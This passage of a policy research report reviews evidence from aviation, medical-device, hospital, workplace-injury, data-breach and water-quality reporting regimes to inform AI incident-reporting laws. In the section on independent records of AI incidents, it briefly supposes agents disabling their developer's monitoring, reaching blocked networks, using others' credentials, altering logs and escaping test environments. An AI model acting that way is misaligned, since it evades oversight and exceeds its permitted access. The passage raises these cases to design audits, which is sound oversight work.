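The waiver is a strong incentive to report, and AOPA notes that pilots often file to qualify for it. Pilots have less reason to file when they are sure nobody else noticed the mistake, so the reports may leave out some of the errors that are hardest to discover in other ways.

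Air traffic controllers now have a separate reporting program. According to the inspector general's *Report on FAA's Air Traffic Safety Action Program* (2012), the FAA can't discipline the employee involved once a committee from the agency and the controllers' union accepts a report. Flight Safety Foundation figures suggest that controllers used the program heavily. It received 8,474 reports in 2010, while controllers never sent NASA more than 1,689 directly in any year between 2001 and 2011. The program's reports include complaints about procedures and equipment, so controllers did not necessarily admit five times as many errors.

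### Denmark's change in 2001

Denmark combined a duty to report with immunity for those who did. In 1997, a freedom of information request forced its aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. The next year, the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen, 2007).

Danish controllers also risked prosecution when they let two aircraft come closer together than the rules allowed, an event known as a loss of separation. In 2000, the head of their association said on national television that controllers did not report these events because they feared punishment and exposure. In May 2001, Parliament unanimously passed a law to address the problem.

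The law introduced fines for failing to report and for revealing a reporter's identity. Controllers who reported within 72 hours were immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases involving accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The regulator had to publish anonymized statistics twice a year.

The system opened on August 15, 2001. Naviair, the company that employs Denmark's controllers, says in EUROCONTROL's *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006) that it received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 the year before.

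Naviair warns against comparing those yearly totals, because the new law also made controllers report many kinds of event that they previously did not have to. Losses of separation are a fairer comparison, since controllers had to report them under both systems. Those reports rose from about 15 a year before the change to between 40 and 50 a year two years after it.

This result is weak evidence that a notification duty alone increases reporting. If controllers already had to report losses of separation, the duty can't explain why reports tripled. The likely causes are immunity, confidentiality and Naviair's campaign to persuade controllers that these promises were real. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes the old system as non-mandatory, which conflicts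 with Naviair's account. But it also covers pilots, whose reports rose by more than 75%, so it may be describing the rules for them.

Experience elsewhere also suggests that fear of punishment strongly discourages reporting. In 1998, a Delta airliner abandoned its takeoff at Amsterdam when the pilots saw another plane being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers. They received no punishment, but the case led to a 50% fall in reporting, according to Eurocontrol in an article by the journalist Julian Moxon. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) likewise notes that confidential reporting can drop sharply or stop when courts threaten to expose those who report.

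These findings support keeping AI incident reports confidential, but they concern individuals who feared losing their livelihoods. An AI company's managers may worry more about lawsuits and losing customers, and a promise not to discipline an engineer doesn't protect the company from either. But the promise could make the engineer more willing to tell the managers what happened.

### More reports and fewer accidents

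A rise in reports can mean that people are more honest, that the rules cover more events, that there are more flights or that flying has become more dangerous. Suppose controllers have 100 losses of separation in a year and report 15 of them. After a reform, they have 80 and report 44. The number of reports has nearly tripled even though flying has become safer. If they had 300 losses and still reported 15% of them, they would file almost the same number of reports, 45, but the danger would have tripled.

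In 2001, when Denmark's aviation regulator published its first figures under a new reporting law, most of the press coverage was about how unsafe Danish aviation appeared to be. Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, pointed out that a company willing to collect reports will at first look less safe than one that isn't.

The reports helped Danish officials find a specific danger. In autumn 2002, the regulator began a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft is on a runway when it shouldn't be. The regulator traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 in the next three years.

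The early rise probably reflects greater awareness. The later fall is encouraging. It is unlikely to reflect a general loss of interest in reporting, because total reports averaged about 3,700 a year through early 2007, slightly above the 2002 figure. But Christensen's presentation does not compare the airport with similar ones that had no campaign, and private pilots might have become less willing to report this particular mistake.

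The Commission's evaluation made a broader attempt to link reporting to accidents. It used trends from 2009 to 2015 to predict what would have happened without the EU regulation, which took effect in November 2015. The number of reports added to the central European database each year rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, well above the prediction. Reports also became about 10% more complete.

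The accident rate fell from 3.5 per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 afterward. But it had been falling since 2014, and other safety measures were in force at the same time. The evaluators wrote that they could draw no firm conclusion about whether the regulation had reduced accidents, which fits their evidence better than their other conclusion, that it had helped "to some extent".

EU countries already had mandatory reporting under a 2003 directive. The new regulation extended it and added voluntary systems, stronger protections and rules for analysis. The comparison is therefore between a weaker and a stronger system, so even a clear result would not have shown the effect of introducing a notification duty.

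The evaluation also gives reason to doubt that all the extra reports led to repairs. National authorities spent so much effort collecting and processing reports that they had little time left for analysis, and they took a limited number of preventive actions. In one workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to a report after they submitted it. American banks have the same complaint about their suspicious activity reports.

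The evaluators estimated that the regulation's benefits were 1.14 times its costs, so fairly small changes in the assumptions could make the costs larger than the benefits.

Reports can also miss most incidents, so the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. A Eurocontrol official told FlightGlobal that for every incident controllers reported, probably more than 10 went unreported, though this was his belief rather than a measurement.

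### What else keeps flying safe

A notice to the NTSB starts an investigation by people who don't run the airline or write most of the rules it must follow. European law also separates accident investigators from safety regulators. Investigators can therefore blame a crash partly on the regulator's mistakes, which an agency investigating itself might be reluctant to do.

Investigators also get evidence that the operator didn't choose. After a loss of separation, Naviair's own investigators collect radar and voice recordings and interview the controllers. They must finish a report within 10 weeks, and its main purpose is to recommend changes. Other airlines and manufacturers can learn from investigators' published findings, and European countries must publish an anonymized safety review every year.

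Aviation regulators can then make companies act. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order about an unsafe aircraft, as it did nine days after the Lion Air crash. It can also ground a model, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX after the second crash. The European Commission has comparable powers over AI models, but California's Office of Emergency Services does not.

Mandatory notification probably does little to help regulators discover major accidents, which airlines can hardly hide. In those cases, it mainly gets investigators to the site sooner and protects the evidence. It matters more for near misses and hidden defects, which outsiders might otherwise never hear about. The Danish runway campaign is the best example here of such reports plausibly improving safety.

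None of this evidence can show how much of aviation's safety record comes from notification. An AI law that copied only the duty to report would leave out the investigations, the protection for staff and the power to order repairs. But those also depend on someone reporting the problem. The FAA could have ordered Boeing to repair the MAX alert at any time in 2018, but for most of that year it didn't know the alert was broken.

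## Audits of missing and late reports in other industries

The number of reports an agency receives doesn't show how many it should have received. To estimate the shortfall, an auditor needs a second record of the same events, made by someone else for a different reason. Hospitals, for example, record amputations as part of treating patients, whether or not the employer reports them. The auditor matches the hospitals' records with the employers' reports by name, date and type of injury. An amputation that appears only in the hospitals' records is probably one that the employer failed to report.

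If each report states when the company learned of the event, an auditor can also calculate how long the company took to file. This requires only the agency's own records, but it can't detect missing reports, so a company that never filed any would appear fully compliant.

### Late reports about medical devices

Medical device manufacturers must report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it has malfunctioned. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the dates on 4,432,548 reports that 3,028 manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022.

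| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, said that more than 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline. That figure includes the reports without a usable date, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with valid dates, were definitely late, and 1,004 of the late reports concerned deaths. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk class of devices, compared with 6.9% for the lowest.

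Three manufacturers filed 54.8% of the late reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025): Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). But a large company can top such a list simply by filing a lot of reports. The average manufacturer filed 23.4% of its reports late, according to the trade publication Medical Device Network. That is well above the rate for all reports combined, so companies that file few reports must tend to be late more often.

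Late reports also tended to arrive in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of late reports, and the FDA received all of that monitor's late reports in the month its manufacturer recalled it. In AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Everhart said the bunching suggests that manufacturers "might be sitting on this information, maybe not in a nefarious way".

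Becton Dickinson gave the trade publication MedTech Dive a more innocent explanation. After an inspection in March 2020, the company searched 2 million service records going back to 2018 and found events it had not reported. By this account, it had the evidence but didn't recognize what it meant until the inspection prompted a review. The Philips case is more troubling because journalists found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports about its breathing machines before it notified the FDA. Philips recalled more than 15 million of the machines in 2021.

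The dates don't show whether a late report was an oversight or concealment. Everhart and colleagues suspect that weak enforcement leads manufacturers to expect the FDA to tolerate lateness. They recommend warning letters and follow-up action, and want the FDA to make manufacturers state when they learned of each event. California's AI law has the same gap, since its four-item report must include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. Cal OES would have to ask for the discovery date to tell whether a developer met the 15-day deadline.

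### Harm that hospitals did not record or pass on

Hospital staff may never enter a reportable event in the hospital's internal incident system, or the hospital may record it but not tell the authorities. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) measured both failures.

For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, HHS OIG reviewers read the medical records of a nationally representative sample of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. They identified 299 cases in which care had harmed a patient, then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had captured each one. Of the 266 cases for which hospitals answered, they had definitely captured 94 (35%) and missed about half.

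Staff failed to report events mainly because they didn't think of them as harm. They regarded 46% of the missed cases as known complications or side effects, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. In another 16%, it was not standard practice to record that kind of event. The HHS inspector general's first check, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), estimated that hospitals missed an even higher share of cases, 86%, including 61% that staff had not perceived as reportable.

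Most of these failures were legal, because notification laws cover a much narrower set of events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) compared the 94 captured cases with the rules of each state and of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare.

| Duty | Captured cases it covered | Cases reported |
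|---|---|---|
| Federal rules on infections that patients catch in hospital | 9 | 4 |
| State rules on serious harm | 8 | 1 |
| Either (two cases fell under both) | 15 | 5 |

Some hospitals misapplied the definitions. One didn't report an intestinal infection because staff believed the patient had it on admission, but the reviewing physicians found that it had developed more than three days later. In other cases, nobody at the hospital knew whether anyone had filed a report. The seven cases that hospitals did not report to states included two deaths and two permanent injuries. One of these patients died after a five-day delay in surgery for dying intestinal tissue, and hospital staff could not confirm whether they had reported the case.

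HHS OIG counted "don't know" as a failure to report, so the true reporting rate may be somewhat better than 5 in 15. The audit also left out reportable cases that hospitals never captured, and including them would lower the rate unless hospitals reported events they had not recorded. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise national estimate, but an earlier audit found a similar problem. State rules required hospitals to report 35 of the 293 cases of harm it examined, and hospitals reported only 3.

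The legal duty may still have made some difference. Of the 79 captured cases that hospitals did not have to report, they reported 7, or 9%, compared with a third of those they had to report. The two groups involved different kinds of events, though, so the duty may not explain the gap.

### Severe injuries at work

Since January 2015, American employers have had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), or its state equivalent, within 24 hours when a worker loses an eye, suffers an amputation or is admitted to hospital as an inpatient because of an injury at work. Previously, they had to report hospitalizations only if an incident put at least three workers in hospital.

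*Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (Michaels, 2016) counted 10,388 reports in the first year. Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, believed that employers had failed to report "perhaps 50% or more" of severe injuries, based partly on the number of workers' compensation claims. Large employers had filed most of the reports, so he suspected that many smaller ones didn't know about the rule. Others knew about it but thought that staying silent would have few consequences.

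State researchers later checked this by matching individual cases. *Employer Compliance with OSHA Requirement to Report Amputations* (Grattan, Davis and colleagues, 2017) covered Massachusetts. In Michigan, *Evaluation of the characteristics of injured workers and employer compliance* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2024) used hospital records of amputations. The same team's earlier paper, *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (2022), examined overnight hospital stays.

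| Injuries studied | Independent record | Injuries identified | Reported by employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious amputations, Massachusetts | Workers' compensation claims | 120 | 38 (32%) |
| Amputations, Michigan, 2016–2018 | Hospital records | 1,366 | 575 (42.1%) |
| Hospitalizations, Michigan, 2016–2018 | Hospital records | 2,887 | 1,260 (43.6%) |

In the Michigan data, hospitals reported 1,153 amputations and employers reported 575, but only 362 appeared on both lists. The totals include every injury on either list because the hospital records were incomplete too.

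Researchers can also use that overlap to estimate how many amputations were on neither list, a method called capture–recapture. Hospitals had records of 362 of the 575 amputations that employers reported, or 63%. If the 1,153 cases in hospital records were also 63% of all amputations, the total was about 1,831, including 465 on neither list. Reilly and colleagues got the same estimate of 465 from a more elaborate model, with a 95% confidence interval of 370 to 561. On that estimate, employers reported only 31% of amputations. The simple calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an injury more likely to be on the other. A lost hand is probably more likely than a lost fingertip to reach both lists, in which case the true total would be higher.

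Ignorance of the rule probably explains a lot of the under-reporting. Employers with ten or fewer workers reported 18.2% of amputations, while those with at least 250 reported 67.9%. But large companies usually have staff who know the rules, and they still failed to report about a third of amputations. An amputation is about as clear a trigger as lawmakers could write. AI developers have to apply much vaguer ones, such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", so even large developers may not report everything.

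Employers in Michigan also filed reports the law didn't require. Besides 1,260 valid reports of hospitalizations, they sent 257 about events such as heart attacks, car crashes and emergency room visits without an overnight stay. A regulator can therefore receive too many irrelevant reports while missing most of the relevant ones.

Some employers hid what they knew. After a staffing agency reported that a worker had lost a finger, one manufacturer parked forklifts in front of the doors to a production line, turned off the lights and told the workers there to keep quiet. Another employer waited three days to report a fall from a roof. During that time, he bought the safety equipment he should have provided and coached workers to say they had always had it.

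Employers who reported late often escaped punishment. *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2018), an audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, examined 21 deaths and severe injuries that employers had reported 2 to 47 days after the event. It concluded that OSHA should have penalized the employer in 17 of these cases but had not. When OSHA issued citations for late or missing reports, the initial penalties averaged about $2,800. OSHA had raised the standard penalty for not reporting a severe injury from $1,000 to $5,000 in 2016, and it fined one employer $70,000 for willfully failing to report. In Michigan, the share of injuries that employers reported did not rise significantly between 2016 and 2018.

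### What OSHA did with the reports

OSHA sent inspectors in response to about a third of the 2015 reports. In 62% of cases, it asked the employer to investigate and propose a remedy. Michaels thought this approach worked well and used far fewer staff. The reports also revealed at least one pattern that OSHA had not noticed. Its Atlanta office saw that workers in supermarkets and restaurants kept losing fingertips to food slicers, and sent safety advice to more than 3,000 locations.

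In the later audit's sample of 63 investigations by employers, the employer always described the changes it planned to make to fix the hazard, but in 37 cases OSHA had no evidence that it had made them. OSHA closed one case, in which a worker had lost a finger, on the day it received the employer's plan. Under its own guidance, OSHA should have done inspections in 906 of the 12,364 cases that it left employers to investigate.

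OSHA replied that the law requires employers only to report the injury, not to investigate it or prove that they have removed the hazard. The American state AI laws have the same limitation. When Michigan inspectors visited 327 workplaces where someone had suffered an amputation, 54.7% of the employers had not yet corrected the hazard. The visits included workplaces that only hospitals had reported, so the figure doesn't show how often employers leave a hazard uncorrected after filing a report.

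### Possible independent records of AI incidents

All of these estimates of missing reports required a second record to compare the reports against. The Labor Department's auditors found no study of unreported deaths at work comparable to those on injuries, so they couldn't say how many deaths employers had failed to report. AI incidents have no independent count yet either.

The FDA already receives reports about medical devices that use AI, but they are a poor substitute for dedicated AI incident reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines 943 of these reports and describes extensive missing information. This problem is separate from any failure by companies to report events.

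Victims could provide one independent record of incidents, as Hugging Face did when it announced the July 2026 attack. An auditor could collect such announcements and the breach notices that companies send to privacy regulators, then check whether a developer had reported every incident involving its model. This would work only if the victim noticed the attack and someone could trace it to a model. It would miss an incident in which an agent disabled only its own developer's monitoring.

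Outside evaluators could fill that gap with a method like the hospital audit. They would draw a sample of agent sessions from the developer's records, without knowing which ones the developer had flagged, and look for reportable events. They would then check whether the developer had recorded each event internally and whether it had told the regulator. This would distinguish incidents nobody noticed from those the developer knew about but didn't report.

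Serious AI incidents are much rarer than harm in hospitals. If one session in 100,000 contained a reportable event, a random sample of 10,000 sessions would probably contain none. Evaluators would therefore need to concentrate on suspicious sessions, such as those in which an agent tried to reach a blocked network or used someone else's credentials. They would also have to choose the sessions themselves, because a developer could leave out the worst ones.

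System logs could show when an alert went off and when an engineer first opened it, which would help establish when the reporting period began. But a developer's own logs are not fully independent, because the company can delete them and an AI agent with enough access might alter them. Copies held by a cloud provider or a customer would be more reliable.

Auditors would need a legal right to see any of these records. OSHA told the Labor Department's auditors that workers' compensation data were not readily available in every state. It also said it could do little more about under-reporting without more money or a change in the law on sharing information. The Massachusetts health department could do its study because a statute gave it access to amputation reports.

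Even with access, estimates for AI would be rough because there are so few cases. Suppose developers report 12 incidents in a year, evaluators find 20, and 6 appear on both lists. Capture–recapture would estimate 40 incidents in total, but disputes over two cases could change that estimate to 60 (with 4 matches) or 30 (with 8).

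## Before-and-after studies of new reporting laws

To find out whether a duty to report reduces harm, researchers compare accidents, violations or crimes before and after a law takes effect. Audits can't show this, because they only estimate how many injuries employers failed to report. The most useful before-and-after studies concern American rules on data breaches, drinking water, mines and workplace safety. In most of them, the information reached customers, investors or the press as well as a regulator, so the studies are only indirect evidence about confidential reports.

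### Comparing places with and without a law

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) illustrates the basic method with two states. Colorado adopted a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data leaked, while New Mexico had no such law. Reports of identity theft in Colorado fell from 92.5 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 89 in 2007, while New Mexico's rose by 4.5, from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado's rate would also have risen by 4.5 without the law, it would have reached 97, so the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 8 reports per 100,000 people.

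This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two states would have followed parallel trends without the law. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years. They also prefer to use many states, since one very active gang of thieves could distort a comparison of two. When states adopt a law at different times, researchers can compare the early adopters with the late ones until the late adopters' own laws begin. If no single state is a good match, researchers can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of states without the law. They choose the weights so that the average tracks the first state's outcomes before its law began.

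Comparing states with and without a reporting law can still mislead. A legislature may act because identity theft has just jumped, and a return to normal would look like an effect of the law. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, checked for this and found that states with more identity theft did not adopt breach laws any earlier or faster. A law can also affect the states without one. A national retailer that improves its security to comply with Colorado's law will probably protect its customers in those states too, which makes the law look less effective than it is.

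Before-and-after studies of reporting laws are hard to interpret because the laws change how many events are recorded. Before states required companies to report data breaches, companies could often keep quiet about them, so the recorded total was likely to rise as states adopted the laws, even if security was improving. Denmark's aviation regulator faced the same problem in 2001, when new reports made flying look more dangerous.

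Romanosky and colleagues therefore measured identity theft using complaints from victims instead of notices from companies. The law could still affect the number of complaints, since people who receive breach notices may become more alert to identity theft and more likely to complain about it. The researchers adjusted for this using newspaper coverage of identity theft in each state, and their result held.

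### Breach notices to the people affected

Romanosky and colleagues analyzed complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009, by which time 45 states had breach laws. They divided each year in two, giving 800 observations, and adjusted for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. In their published paper, the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. In a prepublication version, the reduction was 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%.

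The result is fragile. An even earlier draft found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* Another estimate in the pre-publication version, based on complaints per 100,000 people, shows a smaller reduction of about 4% that is only marginally significant.

The complaints also covered theft from stolen wallets and mail, which breach laws can't prevent. In one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, businesses had controlled the stolen information in 35% of cases. If the same was true of the complaints, a 6.1% fall in the total would mean a fall of about 17% in the cases that businesses could influence. That seems a large effect for notification letters, especially as many people ignore them. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of 163,000 consumers took up free credit monitoring.

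Later studies disagree about the laws' effects. Using synthetic controls and data through 2020, Kesari estimated that the basic breach laws reduced identity theft complaints by 5.55%. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no systemic evidence that the laws had reduced breaches. Their data came from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which compiles details of breaches, according to George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024). Fuller reporting could therefore have hidden a real decline. But Kesari notes that Vaaler and Greenwood also found no effect on identity theft complaints, which fuller reporting of breaches doesn't explain. The basic laws may have reduced identity theft by around 6%, or they may have had almost no effect on it.

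These notices may also harm companies less than legislators assumed. In September 2014, the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that hackers had been stealing card data from the retailer Home Depot, which later put the number of cards at 56 million. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tracked debit card sales at 302 Home Depot stores for 20 weeks around the announcement. Lowe's, the chain's main competitor, had a store within three miles of 188 of them, so customers there could easily switch. Sales at these stores did not fall relative to those at the other 114.

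Sales varied so much that the estimate can't rule out a relative fall of about 16%. The estimate for visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than 5% unlikely. The comparison can't detect a loss that hit all 302 stores equally. Home Depot warned investors about the cost of lawsuits and repairs after the breach, but not about losing customers.

### Violation reports to water customers

Drinking water provides a more useful comparison, because water suppliers' violations were already reaching the federal environmental regulator, the EPA, before Congress required suppliers to tell their customers. Under a 1996 law, suppliers had to produce annual reports listing their violations, starting with those from 1998. The method depended on the number of people they served:

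- up to 500: provide the report on request
- 501 to 9,999: publish it, for example in a local newspaper
- 10,000 or more: mail it to customers
- 100,000 or more: mail it and post it online

These thresholds let researchers compare suppliers under different rules while adjusting for size. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. Severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

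Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the analysis to 46,900 suppliers nationwide. They matched suppliers that had to publish a report with similar ones that did not. Publication reduced health-related violations by about 33%, or roughly four violations a year for every 100 suppliers. The effect lasted until their data ended in 2001. As a check, they repeated the analysis with false start dates in each year from 1994 to 1997, when the rule did not exist, and found no effect.

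Baker and colleagues could no longer detect the national effect when they left out suppliers serving more than 10,000 people and allowed more flexibly for differences in size. They also found no clear extra benefit from mailing the report, although the Massachusetts result was about mailing. Both studies found that disclosure helped, but their results differ on which kind did.

Recorded violations can also fall without the water getting cleaner. Earlier research found that some suppliers sampled strategically to avoid detecting violations, and Baker and colleagues lacked the records to check whether this happened nationally.

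Baker and colleagues doubt that customer pressure explains the improvement. Households can rarely choose another supplier, and the effect did not clearly vary with local income, race or politics. An annual report also arrives too late for people to avoid contaminated water. Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public notification can help prevent millions* describes research showing that households buy more bottled water after a violation only if they hear about it immediately. Baker and colleagues think it more likely that suppliers learned how to improve their performance by measuring and reporting it.

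If so, a confidential report might have a similar benefit, because the company still has to study its own failure. But the EPA was already receiving reports of these violations, and suppliers improved further when they had to tell customers too. This suggests the audience mattered, or at least that preparing a public document made managers pay more attention than a routine filing did.

### Mine records and press releases

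The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, required mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public, so the law gave the regulator no new information and only made the records more prominent to the public.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* summarizes the results for 151 registered owners. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. In a conference version, both reductions were about 11%, so the estimated effect on injuries depends somewhat on the analysis. Productivity also seems to have declined, which suggests the improvement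 cost money.

Stock prices reacted to the disclosures, and Christensen and colleagues think investors became more aware of safety problems. The comparison assumes that nothing else affected the SEC-registered companies differently at the time. If inspectors or journalists had also begun to watch those companies more closely, the comparison would overstate the effect of the financial reports.

A second case lets researchers separate the effect of publicity from that of punishment. In 2009, the workplace safety regulator OSHA began issuing press releases about violations that led to fines of at least $40,000. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but under the policy only the first gets a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming*, the labor economist Matthew Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to estimate how publicity about one workplace affected others.

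After OSHA issued press releases about some workplaces, others improved their compliance substantially and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, and the effect extended to nearby employers in the same industry, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. Johnson's evidence suggests employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their own workers.

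Johnson describes another measurement problem in his online appendix. Researchers can see a workplace's violations only if OSHA inspects it. If a press release changes which workplaces OSHA inspects, recorded violations could fall even if conditions stay the same. Injuries also fell, which makes it less likely that a change in inspections explains the whole result.

The press releases concerned violations for which OSHA had already imposed a fine. Publicizing incidents that companies had self-reported could be less effective, because other companies might respond by hiding theirs. Incident reports in Danish aviation halved after a freedom of information request exposed earlier ones.

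### Adding a report to the state regulator

Changes to the breach laws provide the closest available test of mandatory reporting to an authority. Some states require companies to notify the attorney general or a similar regulator as well as the people affected. Kesari estimated the effect of each kind of provision separately.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft complaints |
|---|---|
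| Basic duty to tell the people affected | −5.55% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.58% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Fixed time limit for notices | −9.32% |
| No exception for breaches that the company considers low-risk | +4.91% |

Kesari estimates that requiring notice to a regulator reduced complaints by 10.67 per 100,000 people. This result favors notification duties, but the paper's table of results has no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between provisions is due to chance. The estimate excludes six states that added the requirement after 2017, because they had too little data from after the change.

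If a state added notice to the regulator and a time limit in the same amendment, the estimated effect of each could include some of the effect of the other. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff also linked notice to regulators with less identity theft. But according to Kesari, that study linked time limits with more identity theft, while Kesari found less.

Kesari can't tell why notice to a regulator helped. Attorneys general can investigate and sue, so companies may have improved their security because they expected enforcement. Officials may also have helped victims respond to breaches. The companies were telling the public too, so the estimate doesn't show what a confidential notice would have done.

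The increase in states without a low-risk exception is surprising, since those states require more notices. Kesari suggests that companies may invest in security when a proper investigation can excuse them from an embarrassing disclosure. Without the exception, they would lose that incentive. An AI reporting law could have a similar drawback if it required developers to report every escape from a test environment, however well they had contained it. But a confidential report is less embarrassing than a letter to every customer, so the lost incentive would be smaller.

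### Companies that reported their own violations

The EPA's 1995 policy of lower penalties for self-reported violations provides a different kind of evidence. These reports go to the regulator, as AI incident reports do, but they are voluntary and rewarded.

Pfaff and Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that companies mostly disclosed minor violations. The disclosed violations were more likely to concern reporting failures, and less likely to concern emissions, than those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. A factory might admit to filing a form late, for example, rather than to releasing too much of a chemical. A rising number of disclosures is therefore weak evidence of success. The difference doesn't prove that companies were hiding worse violations, however, because inspectors presumably concentrate on finding serious ones.

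The EPA's evaluation could not settle the matter. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* reports that the agency's only formal evaluation was a voluntary 1999 survey of a small number of companies that had used the policy. Unsurprisingly, the companies generally liked the policy, since it had lowered their fines.

Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also moved enforcement resources away from these companies. Fewer inspections could by themselves lead to fewer recorded violations, so the improvement in environmental performance is more convincing than the improvement in compliance.

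A 2008 version of the study found that these facilities had fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution. Toffel and Short found this improvement among facilities with clean compliance records, but found no evidence of it among those with a history of problems, which a regulator would most like to change. According to *Virtue or Else* in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short later concluded that monitoring companies works better than warning them.

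Companies chose whether to join the EPA's program, so reporting may not have caused the improvement. Managers who had already decided to clean up a plant would be more likely to disclose its violations. A mandatory rule would also cover managers who had not decided to clean up.

### The missing test of confidential notification

We found no study that separates the effect of compulsory, confidential reporting to an authority from the effects of both publicity and new enforcement, although one may exist. The available results fall into the following groups.

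| Who received the information | Study | Result | Why it doesn't isolate a confidential duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, through voluntary reports | Toffel and Short | Later compliance and environmental performance improved | Companies volunteered and received lower penalties |
| Regulator and affected people | Kesari | Identity theft complaints down 9.58% | Companies also told the public, and regulators could sue |
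| Affected people, under basic breach laws | Romanosky and colleagues | Identity theft down 6.1% | The laws' main purpose was to warn consumers |
| Affected people, under basic breach laws | Vaaler and Greenwood | No clear fall in breaches | Same, and the laws changed how many breaches became known |
| Water customers, in addition to the EPA | Baker and colleagues | Health-related violations down about 33% | The EPA already received the violations |
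| Investors, though the records were already public | Christensen and colleagues | Citations down about 11%, injuries 11% to 13% | The regulator already had the records |
| Everyone, through the press | Johnson | One press release matched 210 inspections | OSHA had already found and fined the violation |

The percentages can't be compared, because water violations, injuries and identity thefts are different outcomes. In the studies of water, mines and press releases, the authority already knew about the violations, and companies improved when a wider audience learned about them. The authority's knowledge alone had not produced those improvements. It may have produced earlier ones, but the studies could not measure them because they began after the authority was informed.

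Confidential reporting duties are hard to study, partly because researchers can't see the reports. European privacy law is close to a suitable case, since companies must tell the data authority about many breaches that they don't have to reveal to the people affected. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) uses official figures to compare how many breaches companies reported per 100,000 inhabitants and per 100,000 firms in nearly every EU country. Those figures can't show whether security improved. The law also took effect across the EU at the same time, in 2018, and brought much larger fines.

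Recent American rules on cyber incidents have not filled this gap in the evidence. The 2022 law for critical infrastructure still had no settled definition of a reportable incident in 2026, so researchers had no clear "after" period to study. The rule requiring banks to report incidents within 36 hours is more promising. It began in May 2022, while credit unions had no equivalent federal rule until September 2023. A researcher could compare how often bank and credit union customers lost access to their accounts before, during and after those 16 months. Customer complaints would provide a measure that doesn't depend on the banks' reports.

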